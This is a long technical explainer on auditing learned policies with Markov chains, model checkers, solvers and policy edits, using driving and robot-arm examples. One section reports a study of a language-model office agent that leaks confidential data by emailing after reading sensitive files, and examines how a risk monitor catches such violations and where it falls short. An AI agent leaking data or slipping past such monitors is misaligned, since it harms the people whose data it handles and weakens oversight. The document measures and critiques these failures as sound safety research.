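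For the household robot, Wang and colleagues calculate that 530 to 100,000 runs would be enough to guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A weaker guarantee, which covers a single property and treats transitions missing from the data as impossible, needs 185 to 1,016 runs. They used 30 per scenario, which they say is too few to certify anything. Even a guaranteed margin of 10 points would be of little use for the invented car, because the margin is larger than the car's 4.1% risk.

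An auditor who counts failures without building a chain also needs 185 runs for the same margin and confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the auditor only wants the failure rate on the tasks in the logs, counting is simpler and needs no Markov assumption. A chain becomes useful when the auditor wants to estimate failure rates on other tasks, such as longer routes.

Transition probabilities can also help auditors estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a collision requires the car to run a red light while another car is crossing, and each of these happens at 1% of red lights. An auditor could estimate each probability from a few thousand lights and multiply them to find that both happen together at one light in 10,000. The product is correct only if the car is as likely to run the light when another car is crossing as when the junction is empty.

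### When the current state isn't enough

That condition is an instance of the Markov assumption that only the current state matters. If a car meets five red lights and runs each one independently with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Without independence, an average of 10% per light tells the auditor much less. Suppose that one light in five controls a left turn, and that the car runs half of those lights and never runs any other. The average is still 10%, but the risk now depends on the route:

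| Route with five red lights | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| No left-turn lights | 0% |
| One left-turn light | 50% |
| Five left-turn lights | 97% |

Splitting the "red light" proposition into two would fix this, if someone suspects that left turns matter.

Violations can also cluster by journey. If it rains on 10% of journeys, and the car runs every red light in the rain and none in dry weather, the chance of at least one violation is 10%. The calculation that assumes independence gives 41%, and it doesn't show that each rainy journey includes five violations. In general, if the car has a 10% chance of running each of the five lights, the probability of at least one violation can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how the violations are related.

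Clustered observations can also make the interval too narrow. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) warns that ignoring the dependence between successive tasks can make reliability estimates overconfident. If the car behaves the same way throughout each journey, fifty red lights from ten journeys may provide little more information than one light from each journey.

An auditor can test for some kinds of memory by fitting a second chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states, and checking whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion is a standard way to make this comparison. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applied it to 15 sets of simulated runs from a process with two-step memory, and the criterion detected the memory in all 15. Comparing predicted and observed times to success detected it in none, so a chain can correctly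 predict how long success takes and still be wrong about what leads to it.

Such tests can detect a dependence only if it affects the order of the recorded states. Wang and colleagues note a similar limit on their guarantees, which cover errors from having too few runs but not errors from leaving something important out of the states.

### What the matrix leaves out

LVIN's matrix gives the chance that the car ignores a red light it has met, but not how often it meets one. In the invented example, the 30% had to come from another source, such as a map or traffic records. If the same policy drove through a city where 60% of stretches end at a red light, its chance of a violation would rise from 4.1% to 13.0%, even though LVIN's matrix would be the same.

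The matrix also assumes that the car recognizes the light. Suppose the camera misses 2% of red lights and the car then drives on as if the road were empty. The unsafe policy would run 11.8% of red lights instead of 10%. The repaired policy would still run 2%, although its matrix gives a rate of zero. Such misses couldn't occur in the 2019 simulations, because the software gave the policy the correct location of every light.

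The chain also omits failures in movement, such as the dropped banana, but an auditor can add some of them. In *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026), the chain for a fruit-picking robot has separate transitions for failing to get into position and failing to pick the fruit, with probabilities that have to be learned from data. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) models mechanical failures in a separate Markov chain, whose states are the robot's possible conditions. It then calculates the chance of reaching each point on a planned path, given that the robot may break down on the way. The paper takes the breakdown probabilities as given, so the accuracy of the result depends on the figures that engineers supply.

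### How well predictions match measured rates

A robot study offers a simple comparison. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains separate policies to reach for an object, grasp it and lift it, then runs them one after another. In 450 runs of the whole task, 64 failed:

| Skill | Runs that got this far | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 450 | 20 | 95.6% |
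| Grasp | 430 | 38 | 91.2% |
| Lift | 392 | 6 | 98.5% |

The three rates multiply to 85.8%, exactly the measured success rate, but they must match because all the numbers come from the same runs. Testing the method requires predicting the success rate from rates measured for each skill on its own. The separately measured rates each differed from those in the table by less than three percentage points, but these differences could combine, so the prediction might have been anywhere from about 78% to 93%.

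The breakdown is useful even without an accurate total because it shows that more than half of the failures happened during grasping. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) proposes using past runs to estimate the failure rate of each transition between assembly skills, so that a planner can add a camera check before the risky ones.

The closest published match between a learned chain and separate test runs comes from simulated data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* generated 400 runs for each of seven imitation agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of each set and compared its predictions with the other half. Predicted and measured success rates differed by at most 5.3 percentage points at every number of steps up to 50. With 200 test runs, sampling error alone could cause differences that large. As the paper makes clear, a true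 Markov chain produced the data, so the experiment tests the fitting procedure and not whether real agents behave like Markov chains.

#### A chain fitted to real agent runs

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, used 357 simulated runs of an office agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet. The agent is allowed to read confidential files and to send emails, but an email sent after reading a confidential file could leak data. The chain therefore tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

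With all the tasks combined, the chain gives a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps of reaching the mild level. The separate chains for each type of task give very different answers:

| Type of task | Chance of a violation within five steps of "mild" | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 85.1% | 100 of 100 |
| Data handling | 56% to 67% | 80 of 100 |
| System administration | below 5% | 4 of 90 |
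| Code debugging | below 5% | 2 of 67 |

The two columns measure different things, since a run may last more than five steps and may never reach the mild level. The same tasks still appear dangerous in both. The combined figure of 46.3% doesn't describe any of the four types.

The auditor would not have discovered the problem by calculating an interval. The entry for going directly from mild to violated is 0.13, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.16. Using those limits in the published matrix gives a five-step risk of roughly 41% to 52%, far from both 85% and 5%. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from having too few runs, but not for the error from averaging over different kinds of task.

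The combined chain also makes the mild level look more dangerous than the critical one, which has a five-step risk of 29.5%. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that mild states occur mostly in the communication and research tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within each type of task, higher levels do carry more risk.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's most alarming result is that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety, with probability 1. This follows from how they built the chain, in which "violated" is the only absorbing state and there is no state for finishing the task. The invented car would also have a violation probability of 1 if reaching the destination sent it back to driving. They accept that real agents finish and stop, and recommend using the risk over a limited number of steps.

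They also built a monitor that raises an alarm when the predicted risk gets too high. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. It did much better than a language model judging each step, which caught 52.6% with 38.2% false alarms. But the monitor has access to the type of task, and this may explain nearly all of its success. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, and nothing else, would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full set of runs (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%).

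The number of past states used made less difference than the type of task. A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption, and using the last three states instead of one raised the accuracy of predicting the next state from 75.3% to 83.6%. But a monitor based on the last two states had exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates as the original. Errors in the labels may matter more. The labelling software detects that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the labelled violations may have been harmless.

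#### Alarms and calibrated probabilities

Wang and colleagues' driving monitor raises an alarm when the calculated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.3, it warned of every violation in their tests and raised no false alarms on safe runs, but in one scenario involving the red-light rule, the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increased the false-alarm rate to 75%, and at 0.7 the rate reached 100%.

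Those false alarms suggest that the chains overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues attribute them mainly to strict thresholds and partly to errors in the estimated probabilities. Another likely cause is that the chains were learned from scenarios chosen because they lead to violations. Wang and colleagues call the calculated risks well calibrated, giving the example of a 47.15% risk of collision for a slow car making a left turn. But their evaluation measures warning times and false alarms, not how often collisions followed such states.

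The choice of states also limits how well this approach transfers to other agents. When Cho and colleagues reproduced the ProbGuard calculation on SWE-agent's logs, they had no safety-related propositions to define the states, so they used the agent's latest activity. Each run's highest calculated risk separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. This was the best result from 20 settings, and their own classifier scored 0.799.

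Even a high AUROC would only show that failing runs tend to get higher scores. To check whether the probabilities are right, an auditor can hold back some runs, pick one step at random from each, and group the runs by the calculated risk at that step. Out of 100 runs with a calculated risk of about 40%, roughly 40 should go on to fail. If only 10 do, the chain may still be useful for raising alarms, but the auditor shouldn't report its numbers as failure rates.

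## Proving properties with model checkers and solvers

Test runs cover only some of what a policy might do, and people reading a rule tend to overlook the cases where it fails. A model checker is a program that covers every case, if the policy and its environment form a finite model. It either confirms that every run of the model meets a requirement or, for most kinds of requirement, returns a run that breaks it, called a counterexample.

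### A rule for a junction

Suppose a car must never enter a junction on red. The auditor writes this as a specification, □¬(junction ∧ red), and then describes the environment. The car is on the approach, at the stop line or in the junction, and the light is green, amber or red. Amber lasts one step, while green and red can last any number of steps. Under the policy, the car waits at the line if the light is red and drives on otherwise. The car acts on the current colour, and the light can change while the car moves.

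The next task is to combine the policy and the environment into one model. For each combination of position and colour, the policy determines what the car does and the environment determines what the light can do. The checker starts from the initial combination and follows every possibility:

| Car and light now | Action | Possible next combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, green | Drive | Line, green; line, amber |
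| Line, green | Drive | Junction, green; junction, amber |
| Line, amber | Drive | Junction, red |

The last row breaks the rule. In the counterexample, the car reaches the line as the light turns amber, drives on, and enters the junction as the light turns red. If the policy instead waits unless the light is green, no run reaches "junction, red", so the rule holds. The car might wait at a red light for any number of steps, so it has infinitely many possible runs, but a program can cover them because they all pass through the same six combinations.

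A counterexample can result from an error in the model of the environment rather than a fault in the policy. A car that never moves satisfies the rule, so the auditor should also require that the car eventually enters the junction. The improved policy fails this requirement, and the counterexample is a light that stays red forever. An auditor who considers that impossible should correct the model of the light and leave the policy unchanged.

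If a policy has memory, each combination also includes its machine state. The LVIN driving policy has a 14 × 14 grid, five machine states and two light colours, which makes 1,960 combinations, a tiny number for a model checker. Checking "the car eventually reaches its destination" on a map without a traffic light would show whether the policy fails there, as its matrix suggests.

### A threshold on the probability

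Auditors can express requirements that involve probability in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, the formula P≤0.01(♦(junction ∧ red)) requires the probability that the car enters the junction on red to be at most 1%.

The model now needs probabilities too. Suppose that at each step a green light turns amber with probability 0.1 and a red light turns green with probability 0.1. The improved policy relies on a camera that mistakes amber or red for green with probability 0.01 at each step. PRISM, a widely used model checker, has a language for such models, and another checker, Storm, can read it as well. This is the command for a car waiting at a red light:

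```
[] pos=line & light=red ->
     0.009 : (pos'=junction)
   + 0.001 : (pos'=junction) & (light'=green)
   + 0.891 : true
   + 0.099 : (light'=green);
```

The condition comes before the arrow and the possible outcomes after it. The 0.009 is the chance that the camera makes a mistake (0.01) and the light stays red (0.9). "True" means that nothing changes.

The checker then solves equations like those for an absorbing Markov chain. The chance of entering on red is 0.92%, so the policy meets the 1% threshold. It would fail a 0.5% threshold, but no single run is enough to prove this, because the most probable violation has a probability of only 0.1%. The counterexample is a set of the seven most probable violations, the fewest whose combined probability exceeds 0.5%. In six of those seven, the camera makes its mistake while the car is waiting at a red light, so engineers should work on that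 case first.

A checker can also calculate the best result that any policy could achieve in the same environment. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to cross a slippery frozen lake, and Storm calculated an 18% chance that the network falls into the water. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives 82.2% as the highest possible chance of crossing this lake, so a better policy would hardly help.

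### Turning a tree into constraints

A checker can't list every combination of speed and distance if they can take any value in a range. For a decision tree, the auditor can instead use a solver, a program that looks for numbers that satisfy a set of constraints or proves that there are none. Trees suit this method because each path is a list of threshold tests, and each test is a linear inequality.

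Consider a tree with a single test, which brakes if the stop line is at most 14.9 metres away. The car starts between 20 and 30 metres from the line at 6 metres per second, and each second of braking reduces its speed by 3 metres per second. Writing $d$ for distance and $v$ for speed, one second of driving becomes

$$(d_t \le 14.9 \wedge v_{t+1} = v_t - 3) \;\vee\; (d_t > 14.9 \wedge v_{t+1} = v_t), \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t - v_t$$

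with one more case that keeps a stopped car at zero. The auditor writes five copies of this, one for each second, and adds the range of starting distances. The last constraint is the opposite of the requirement, namely that the car crosses the line. Any solution is therefore a counterexample.

Here the solver would find a starting distance from which the car fails to stop in time. A car that starts at 26.95 metres is still 14.95 metres away after two seconds, so it brakes a second too late and stops 5 centimetres over the line. Only 2% of starting distances lead to this, so 50 random test runs would have a 36% chance of missing it. If the tree brakes at 15 metres, the constraints have no solution, which proves that the car always stops in time.

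#### What VIPER's trees satisfy

Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 in this way on trees extracted by VIPER. In their toy version of Pong, a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to return a ball that bounces off the other three sides. A game can go on forever, so they proved that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen is on its way back up within 40 steps, which implies that the paddle always returns the ball. The slowest ball they allowed can cross the screen twice in that time.

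The 31-node tree had a perfect score in test games, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed the fault in two ways, by adding a test at the top of the tree and by lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. The longer paddle makes the task easier without changing the policy, so it counts as a repair only if engineers can make the same change to the real equipment.

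| Property | Size of tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: the paddle never misses | 31 nodes before the repair | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole: the pole stays up for ten steps | 3 nodes | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole: the pole returns to balance after a small disturbance | 3 nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf | 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong: small changes to the input don't change the action | 769 nodes | Under 3 seconds per situation |

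Both cart-pole proofs rely on approximations of the physics. The ten-step proof uses a linear approximation, and the test episodes were up to 200 steps long. The balance proof covers only small disturbances. For that proof, Bastani and colleagues had to extract another tree from a different controller, because neither the original network nor its tree was stable, although both had perfect scores.

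For comparison, Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, was run on a network that played Atari Pong from the same seven inputs. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex dates from 2017 and solvers for networks have improved since, so the gap is probably smaller now. Larger trees also take longer to check. The 7,967-node tree trained without VIPER's weights took 36 to 40 seconds per situation.

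### Checking the network itself

An auditor doesn't always need a readable model to prove something. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2022, works with the network as it is. It looks up the network's action in the initial state, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for every new state. The result is a finite Markov chain, which Storm then checks. These are some of the sizes it handled on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

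| Task | States in the environment | States in the chain | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | Negligible |
| Avoiding collisions, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Avoiding collisions, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Avoiding collisions, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | Failed |

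Including only the actions the network chooses makes the model smaller. For the 10 × 10 grid, this reduces the number of transitions from 118.6 million, at which Storm ran out of memory, to 29.3 million.

Exact checks of this kind can reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. Gross had language models write the weights of small networks directly, without training, and checked the networks with Storm. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. After a language model edited the weights to match more of the optimal actions, accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. This can happen because accuracy includes states that the taxi never reaches, and a single bad choice on its usual route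 can make every run fail.

In the same study, six networks completed two jobs with probability 1, but when the taxi had a third job to do, two of the six completed it with probability 0. The proof for two jobs remained correct, but it covered nothing after the second job, so an auditor could not rely on it for a third.

The closest example to imitation learning is Gross (2026), *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The treatment policy is a network that learned first by behaviour cloning from an optimal policy that Storm had calculated, and then by reinforcement learning. Its environment is a model with 717 states, derived from about 17,000 patient records, and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Storm calculated a survival probability of 87.51% under the network, the highest that any policy can achieve in this model. The lowest possible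 is 63.3%.

Storm's result doesn't show how the network chooses its treatments. Gross shuffled the inputs and found that the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. The network may mostly be continuing or adjusting the last dose, which could fail with other patients. The proof can't rule out such failures, because each state stands for a cluster of similar patients and the network receives only the cluster's average values. It hasn't been tested on patients whose values lie between those averages.

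#### Checking one decision at a time

Another approach is to prove properties of single decisions. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes the usual form of such a property, which pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output. For example, if an obstacle is close ahead, the network must not choose "forward". *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains that a solver can take the network and the negation of this requirement as constraints, as with a tree, and return an input that violates the requirement if one exists.

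This works for continuous inputs and needs no model of the environment, but it doesn't cover what happens after the policy acts. The tree that brakes at 14.9 metres would pass a check that it always brakes within that distance, even though the car would still sometimes stop over the line.

To cover whole runs with continuous states, researchers usually replace the network and its environment with a finite approximation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) gives MOSAIC as an example, which builds such an approximation and checks it with PRISM. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), assuming that a finite model represents the environment faithfully is usually unrealistic, and such models grow very quickly as detail increases.

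If a network has no memory and its environment is finite and not too large, an auditor should check the network directly. An extracted tree would still help people understand the policy, but it would add nothing to the proof and might not match the network's behavior. The case for trees is stronger when states are continuous, especially if the developer is willing to deploy the tree itself.

### Policies with memory

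COOL-MC can't check a recurrent network because there is no limit on the number of different hidden states, so the chain would keep growing. An auditor first needs a finite version of the policy. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents LEXPOP, a method that extracts one from recorded runs of the network. LEXPOP is for partially observed problems, in which different states can look the same to the agent, so the agent may have to remember earlier observations.

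The finite version is a controller with a few memory nodes. Its current node and observation determine the probability of each action and of each next node. LEXPOP trains its networks by reinforcement learning, but the extraction step treats them as black boxes, so it should also work on a policy learned by imitation.

Hudák and colleagues extract the controller in two ways. The first uses Alergia with a statistical test that keeps more nodes separate than the usual test does. The second trains another network, SIG, to copy the recorded actions with its memory limited to a fixed number of nodes. Picking a node at random would block the gradients needed for training, so SIG uses a smooth blend of nodes that becomes more like a single choice as training goes on. The researchers then feed every pair of node and observation through SIG and record the resulting probabilities in a table. The user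 sets the number of nodes, which avoids the enormous number of possible states in the rounding method of Koul and colleagues.

To check the controller, LEXPOP combines it with the environment. If the environment is in state $s$, which produces observation $z$, and the controller is at node $n$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ and node $n'$ is

$$\eta(n' \mid n, z) \sum_a \delta(a \mid n, z)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

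where $\delta$ gives the controller's action probabilities, $\eta$ gives its next-node probabilities and $T$ describes the environment. This is a Markov chain over pairs of state and node, which Storm can check. Training took about 23 minutes per problem, and extraction took between 2 and 8 minutes.

These are the probabilities of reaching the target in the three largest of the seven single problems. The figures for LEXPOP are averages over the middle half of ten training runs. SAYNT is a planner that searches for a controller without training a network.

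| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network | Controller from Alergia | Controller from SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The network's figures are estimates from 512 simulated runs, while Storm calculated the controllers' figures. The extracted controllers perform almost as well as the network and clearly better than SAYNT on these problems, though SAYNT did better on a smaller one with 11,000 states.

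Every SIG controller for the single problems has only three memory nodes, but the "evade" problem has about 158,000 possible observations, so a full table for three nodes would have about 474,000 rows. Storm can check a controller that large, but a person can't read it.

#### Proving a result for a whole family

LEXPOP can also handle a family of problems that differ in the environment's behavior or its rewards, which is useful when an auditor does not know exactly which environment a policy will face. After each round of training and extraction, a tool called PAYNT finds the problem in the family on which the controller does worst. LEXPOP adds that problem to the training set and repeats the process until an hour has passed.

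In a family of 3,200 drone problems, the SIG controllers reached the target with a probability of 0.59 in the worst case, compared with 0.01 for RFPG, an earlier method. RFPG did slightly better on families with small environments, such as a rover problem with 86 states and 6,000 variants. Training on randomly chosen problems instead of the worst cases left a much larger gap between the network's training results and the controller's worst-case result.

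Extraction is harder for families, because the policy must also use its memory to identify the variant it is in. In one family with moving obstacles, the controller fell further behind the network as the network improved. A version of SIG trained without the memory limit performed as well as the network, so the limit caused the gap. A worst-case guarantee of this kind applies to the controller, and an auditor can't assume that the network meets it too, even if the network does better in simulation.

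### What has to be true outside the model

If the network still chooses the actions, even a small rate of disagreement with an extracted model weakens what a proof about the model guarantees for the network. Suppose a tree provably never breaks a rule, and the network would choose a different action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the tree reaches. By the same reasoning as in Ross and Bagnell's bound, the network breaks the rule within $T$ steps with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. With 0.1% disagreement and 100 steps, this bound is 10%. The power-grid tree disagreed with its network in 21.7% of test states. At that rate, the bound exceeds 100% for runs of five or more steps, so a proof about the tree would guarantee nothing about the network over such runs.

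The environment model matters just as much, whether the auditor checks a tree or a network. In the junction example, if a green light turned amber with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the chance of entering on red would double to 1.8%, exceeding the 1% threshold. If each camera error lasted for the car's whole time at the line, the chance would be 0.1%. The sepsis model has a similar weakness, since its transition probabilities come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012.

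Detection errors can undermine a proof, as they can a calculated failure rate, unless the auditor includes them in the model, as in the camera example. If nobody knows the error rates, the auditor may still be able to calculate limits on the result. Gross and colleagues did this for a taxi whose fuel gauge can't distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. COOL-MC allows any action the network would choose at any of those levels, and Storm calculates the best and worst results. If the worst result meets the requirement, the imprecise gauge doesn't matter. This works for a gauge with a few levels, but for a camera somebody would first have to list the ways an image can mislead the policy.

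## Editing a policy and testing the edit

If a policy plans with a transition matrix, as LVIN does, a person can correct a faulty rule by changing a few entries, without new demonstrations or training. In the unsafe driving example, changing two entries stopped the car from running red lights. Most faults take more thought to correct, and an edit can easily change more than the person intended.

### Forbidding, ignoring and redirecting

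An edit moves probability within a column, from one next state to another. The new destination determines what the edit does:

- Sending an event to the trap state forbids it, and the planner will go out of its way to avoid it.
- Returning an event to the current state makes the planner ignore it, because it brings no progress.
- Redirecting an event to a different state changes which step of the task it completes.

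An edit meant to forbid an event can easily end up only ignoring it. In the sandwich-only edit by Araki and colleagues, the burger leads back to S0, so the planner neither seeks nor avoids it. The arm makes a pre-programmed grasping movement when it comes near an object, so it might pick up the burger if the burger lay on the shortest route to the sandwich. Sending the burger to the trap state would prevent this, but the burger would then act as an obstacle, and the robot could never finish if the burger blocked the only gap leading to the sandwich.

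### The cabinet edit, entry by entry

In the original cabinet task, the robot first checks whether the cabinet is locked. If it is, the robot fetches the key, unlocks the cabinet and opens it. Someone who already knows the cabinet is locked may want the robot to fetch the key first, and in 2020 Araki and colleagues edited the learned matrix to make the robot do this. They describe the edits by purpose, so some of the state numbers here are inferences from the order of the steps.

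| Current state | Event | Next state before | Next state after | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Check the cabinet | S1 | Trap | Forbid |
| S0 | Get the key | S0 | S2 | Redirect |
| S2 | Get the key | S4 | S2 | Ignore |
| S2 | Check the cabinet | S2 | S4 | Redirect |
| S4 | Get the key | S4 | Trap | Forbid |

The edited robot gets the key in S0, checks the cabinet in S2, and unlocks it in S4. It then opens the cabinet as before. It never enters S1, where it used to find out whether the cabinet was locked.

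The last edit is a precaution to make sure the robot unlocks the cabinet and doesn't go back for the key. It seems unnecessary, because fetching the key in S4 brought no progress, and it could do harm. If the robot dropped the key after checking the cabinet, the edited rule would treat picking it up again as a failure.

The edited matrix also relies on the cabinet being locked. If it were unlocked, the robot would still fetch the key and arrive in S4, where it could progress only by unlocking the cabinet. The original matrix could handle both locked and unlocked cabinets.

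### The robot-arm trials

Araki and colleagues ran each original and edited task 20 times on a robot arm. The 2020 trials used the Bayesian version.

| Task | Successes in 2019 | Successes in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lunchbox, original rule | 18 | 20 |
| Lunchbox, sandwich only, then banana | 19 | 20 |
| Lunchbox, burger only, then banana | 18 | 19 |
| Lunchbox, banana first | 20 | 19 |
| Cabinet, original rule | not tested | 20 |
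| Cabinet, key first | not tested | 17 |

In 2019 the arm succeeded in 75 of 80 runs, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 86% to 98%. The banana slipped out of the hand in four of the five failures, and LVIN planned a bad path in the fifth. All five failures in 2020 were mechanical, such as dropping an object or losing hold of the cabinet key.

Over both years, the original rules succeeded in 58 of 60 runs (97%) and the edited rules in 132 of 140 (94%), so there is no sign that editing did serious damage. The edited cabinet task had the lowest score, but two equally reliable tasks would differ by three or more failures in 20 runs about 23% of the time. If the difference is real, the new order of steps may explain it. The robot now has to hold the key while it checks the cabinet, so a weak grip could cause more failures even if the edit is logically correct.

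### What to check after an edit

1. Run the edited policy in the situations the edit was meant to change, and confirm that it behaves as intended.
2. Calculate the old and new actions for every pair of grid cell and machine state, and list the pairs where they differ.
3. Check that the goal state is still reachable, first in the state machine and then on each map.
4. List every event that leads to the trap state and compare this with the list from before the edit.
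5. Repeat the proofs and rollouts, because the earlier results apply only to the old policy.

The second check is quick for a small planner. The cabinet task has 100 cells and seven machine states, so there are only 700 pairs to compare. Values pass backwards from later states to earlier ones, so an edit can change behaviour only in the edited state and the machine states that can lead to it under the matrix. The banana-first edit changes S0 and S2 of the lunchbox matrix, so it can't affect S3, which leads only to itself, the goal and the trap. In a driving matrix where the car returns to earlier states, an edit can affect more of the states.

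The driving model that learned to value green lights shows why an auditor also has to repeat the old tests. The obvious repair is to make the destination lead to the goal from every working state. The car could then finish on a road without traffic lights, and a test on such roads would show that the edit worked. But the repair would also remove the only thing that makes the car wait at red lights, so the car would probably drive through them. A test on the original roads would reveal this.

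A better repair would give waiting cars their own state and send them to the trap if they drove off before the light turned green. The learned matrix uses the same state for cars at red lights and cars in the left lane, so the auditor would have to separate these first and would end up writing most of the rule by hand.

### Repairing a state machine with a solver

Engineers often write state machines that switch between controllers at numerical thresholds, such as how close a ball must be before a robot kicks it. An engineer watching a recording can usually see that the robot should have kicked, but not which threshold to change or by how much. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) uses a solver to work out the correction. The engineer marks a moment when the machine chose the wrong state and names the right one. The method inserts the sensor readings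 from that moment into the switching rule, which leaves only the thresholds unknown, and the solver looks for the smallest change to them that gives the right state.

In the paper's example, a soccer robot fails to kick a ball that is 40 units to one side. The rule requires this sideways distance to be less than half of a maximum distance, set to 80. Since 40 is not less than 40, the robot keeps moving towards the ball. The solver raises the maximum to 80.5, and the robot kicks.

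An engineer may mark several mistakes, and no single set of thresholds may correct them all. The solver therefore minimises

$$\sum_i w_i + \sum_j |\delta_j|$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change to threshold $j$, and $w_i$ is zero if the repair satisfies correction $i$ and a fixed penalty if it doesn't. A larger penalty makes the solver accept bigger changes in order to satisfy more corrections.

These are the success rates in simulation. The expert had 30 minutes to adjust the thresholds by hand. The overtaking task comes from *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020), an extended version of the study.

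| Task | Corrections given | Before | Expert | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick the ball into the goal | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflect a pass | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Dock with a charger | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtake slower cars | 2 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 86.1% |

All four tasks began with poor settings, so there was plenty of room to improve. The method also raised a physical robot's success rate from about 25% to 73% after three corrections and to about 86% after two more. For the kicking task, an exhaustive search over combinations of six thresholds took 1,300 hours of computing time and did no better than the solver, which took 10 milliseconds.

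#### When the repair breaks something else

The 2020 study also tested a robot that kicked too early and succeeded 78.5% of the time. Holtz and colleagues used a simulation to generate 26 moments when the robot should have waited and one when it should have kicked. Repairing the policy with these examples helped in some parts of the field and hurt in others, leaving the overall success rate at 78.3%. Adding 20 examples of successful kicks for the solver to preserve raised it to 82.6%. Allowing the solver to change only one condition worked about as well, with 82.4%. An auditor who reports a mistake should therefore also supply examples of the behaviour that must not change.

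The smallest repair may also be too small. The decision tree in the braking example brakes at 14.9 metres when it needs to brake at 15. If an auditor marks a failure at 14.95 metres, the smallest repair raises the threshold to 14.95, and half of the starting distances that used to fail will still fail. Repeating the proof would return another counterexample.

The method can't add a state or a transition, and it assumes that each controller works once the machine switches to it. Holtz and colleagues tested it only on hand-written state machines. The thresholds in a tree extracted from an imitation-learned policy are the same kind of number, so the method should work there too, provided the tree controls the robot.

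### Editing trees and programs

People can also edit a tree or program by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to convert trained agents into compact tree-structured programs. It reports edits that corrected misalignments in Atari games, where an agent had learned to pursue something other than the intended goal. The edits take effect only if the developer deploys the program in place of the network.

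Editing a long program by hand is slow and error-prone. Gan, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Can Large Language Models Help Developers with Robotic Finite State Machine Modification?* that developers describe a change in ordinary language and have a language model edit the state machine's code. This could save time, but the developer still has to check whether the language model changed anything else.

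#### InterPReT

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested whether people without technical training can shape a readable policy. In the study, 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, taught a car to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The other half used the InterPReT system, which also accepts instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turns the instructions into a short program with named variables, and training adjusts the program's numbers to match the demonstrations. The user sees a summary of the program in English, watches the car drive, and can then add or remove instructions and demonstrations.

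Participants decided when to stop. The main measure was the car's average speed around the track, which was about 50 for both groups under ordinary conditions.

| Test | InterPReT's advantage in average speed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training track, ordinary start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
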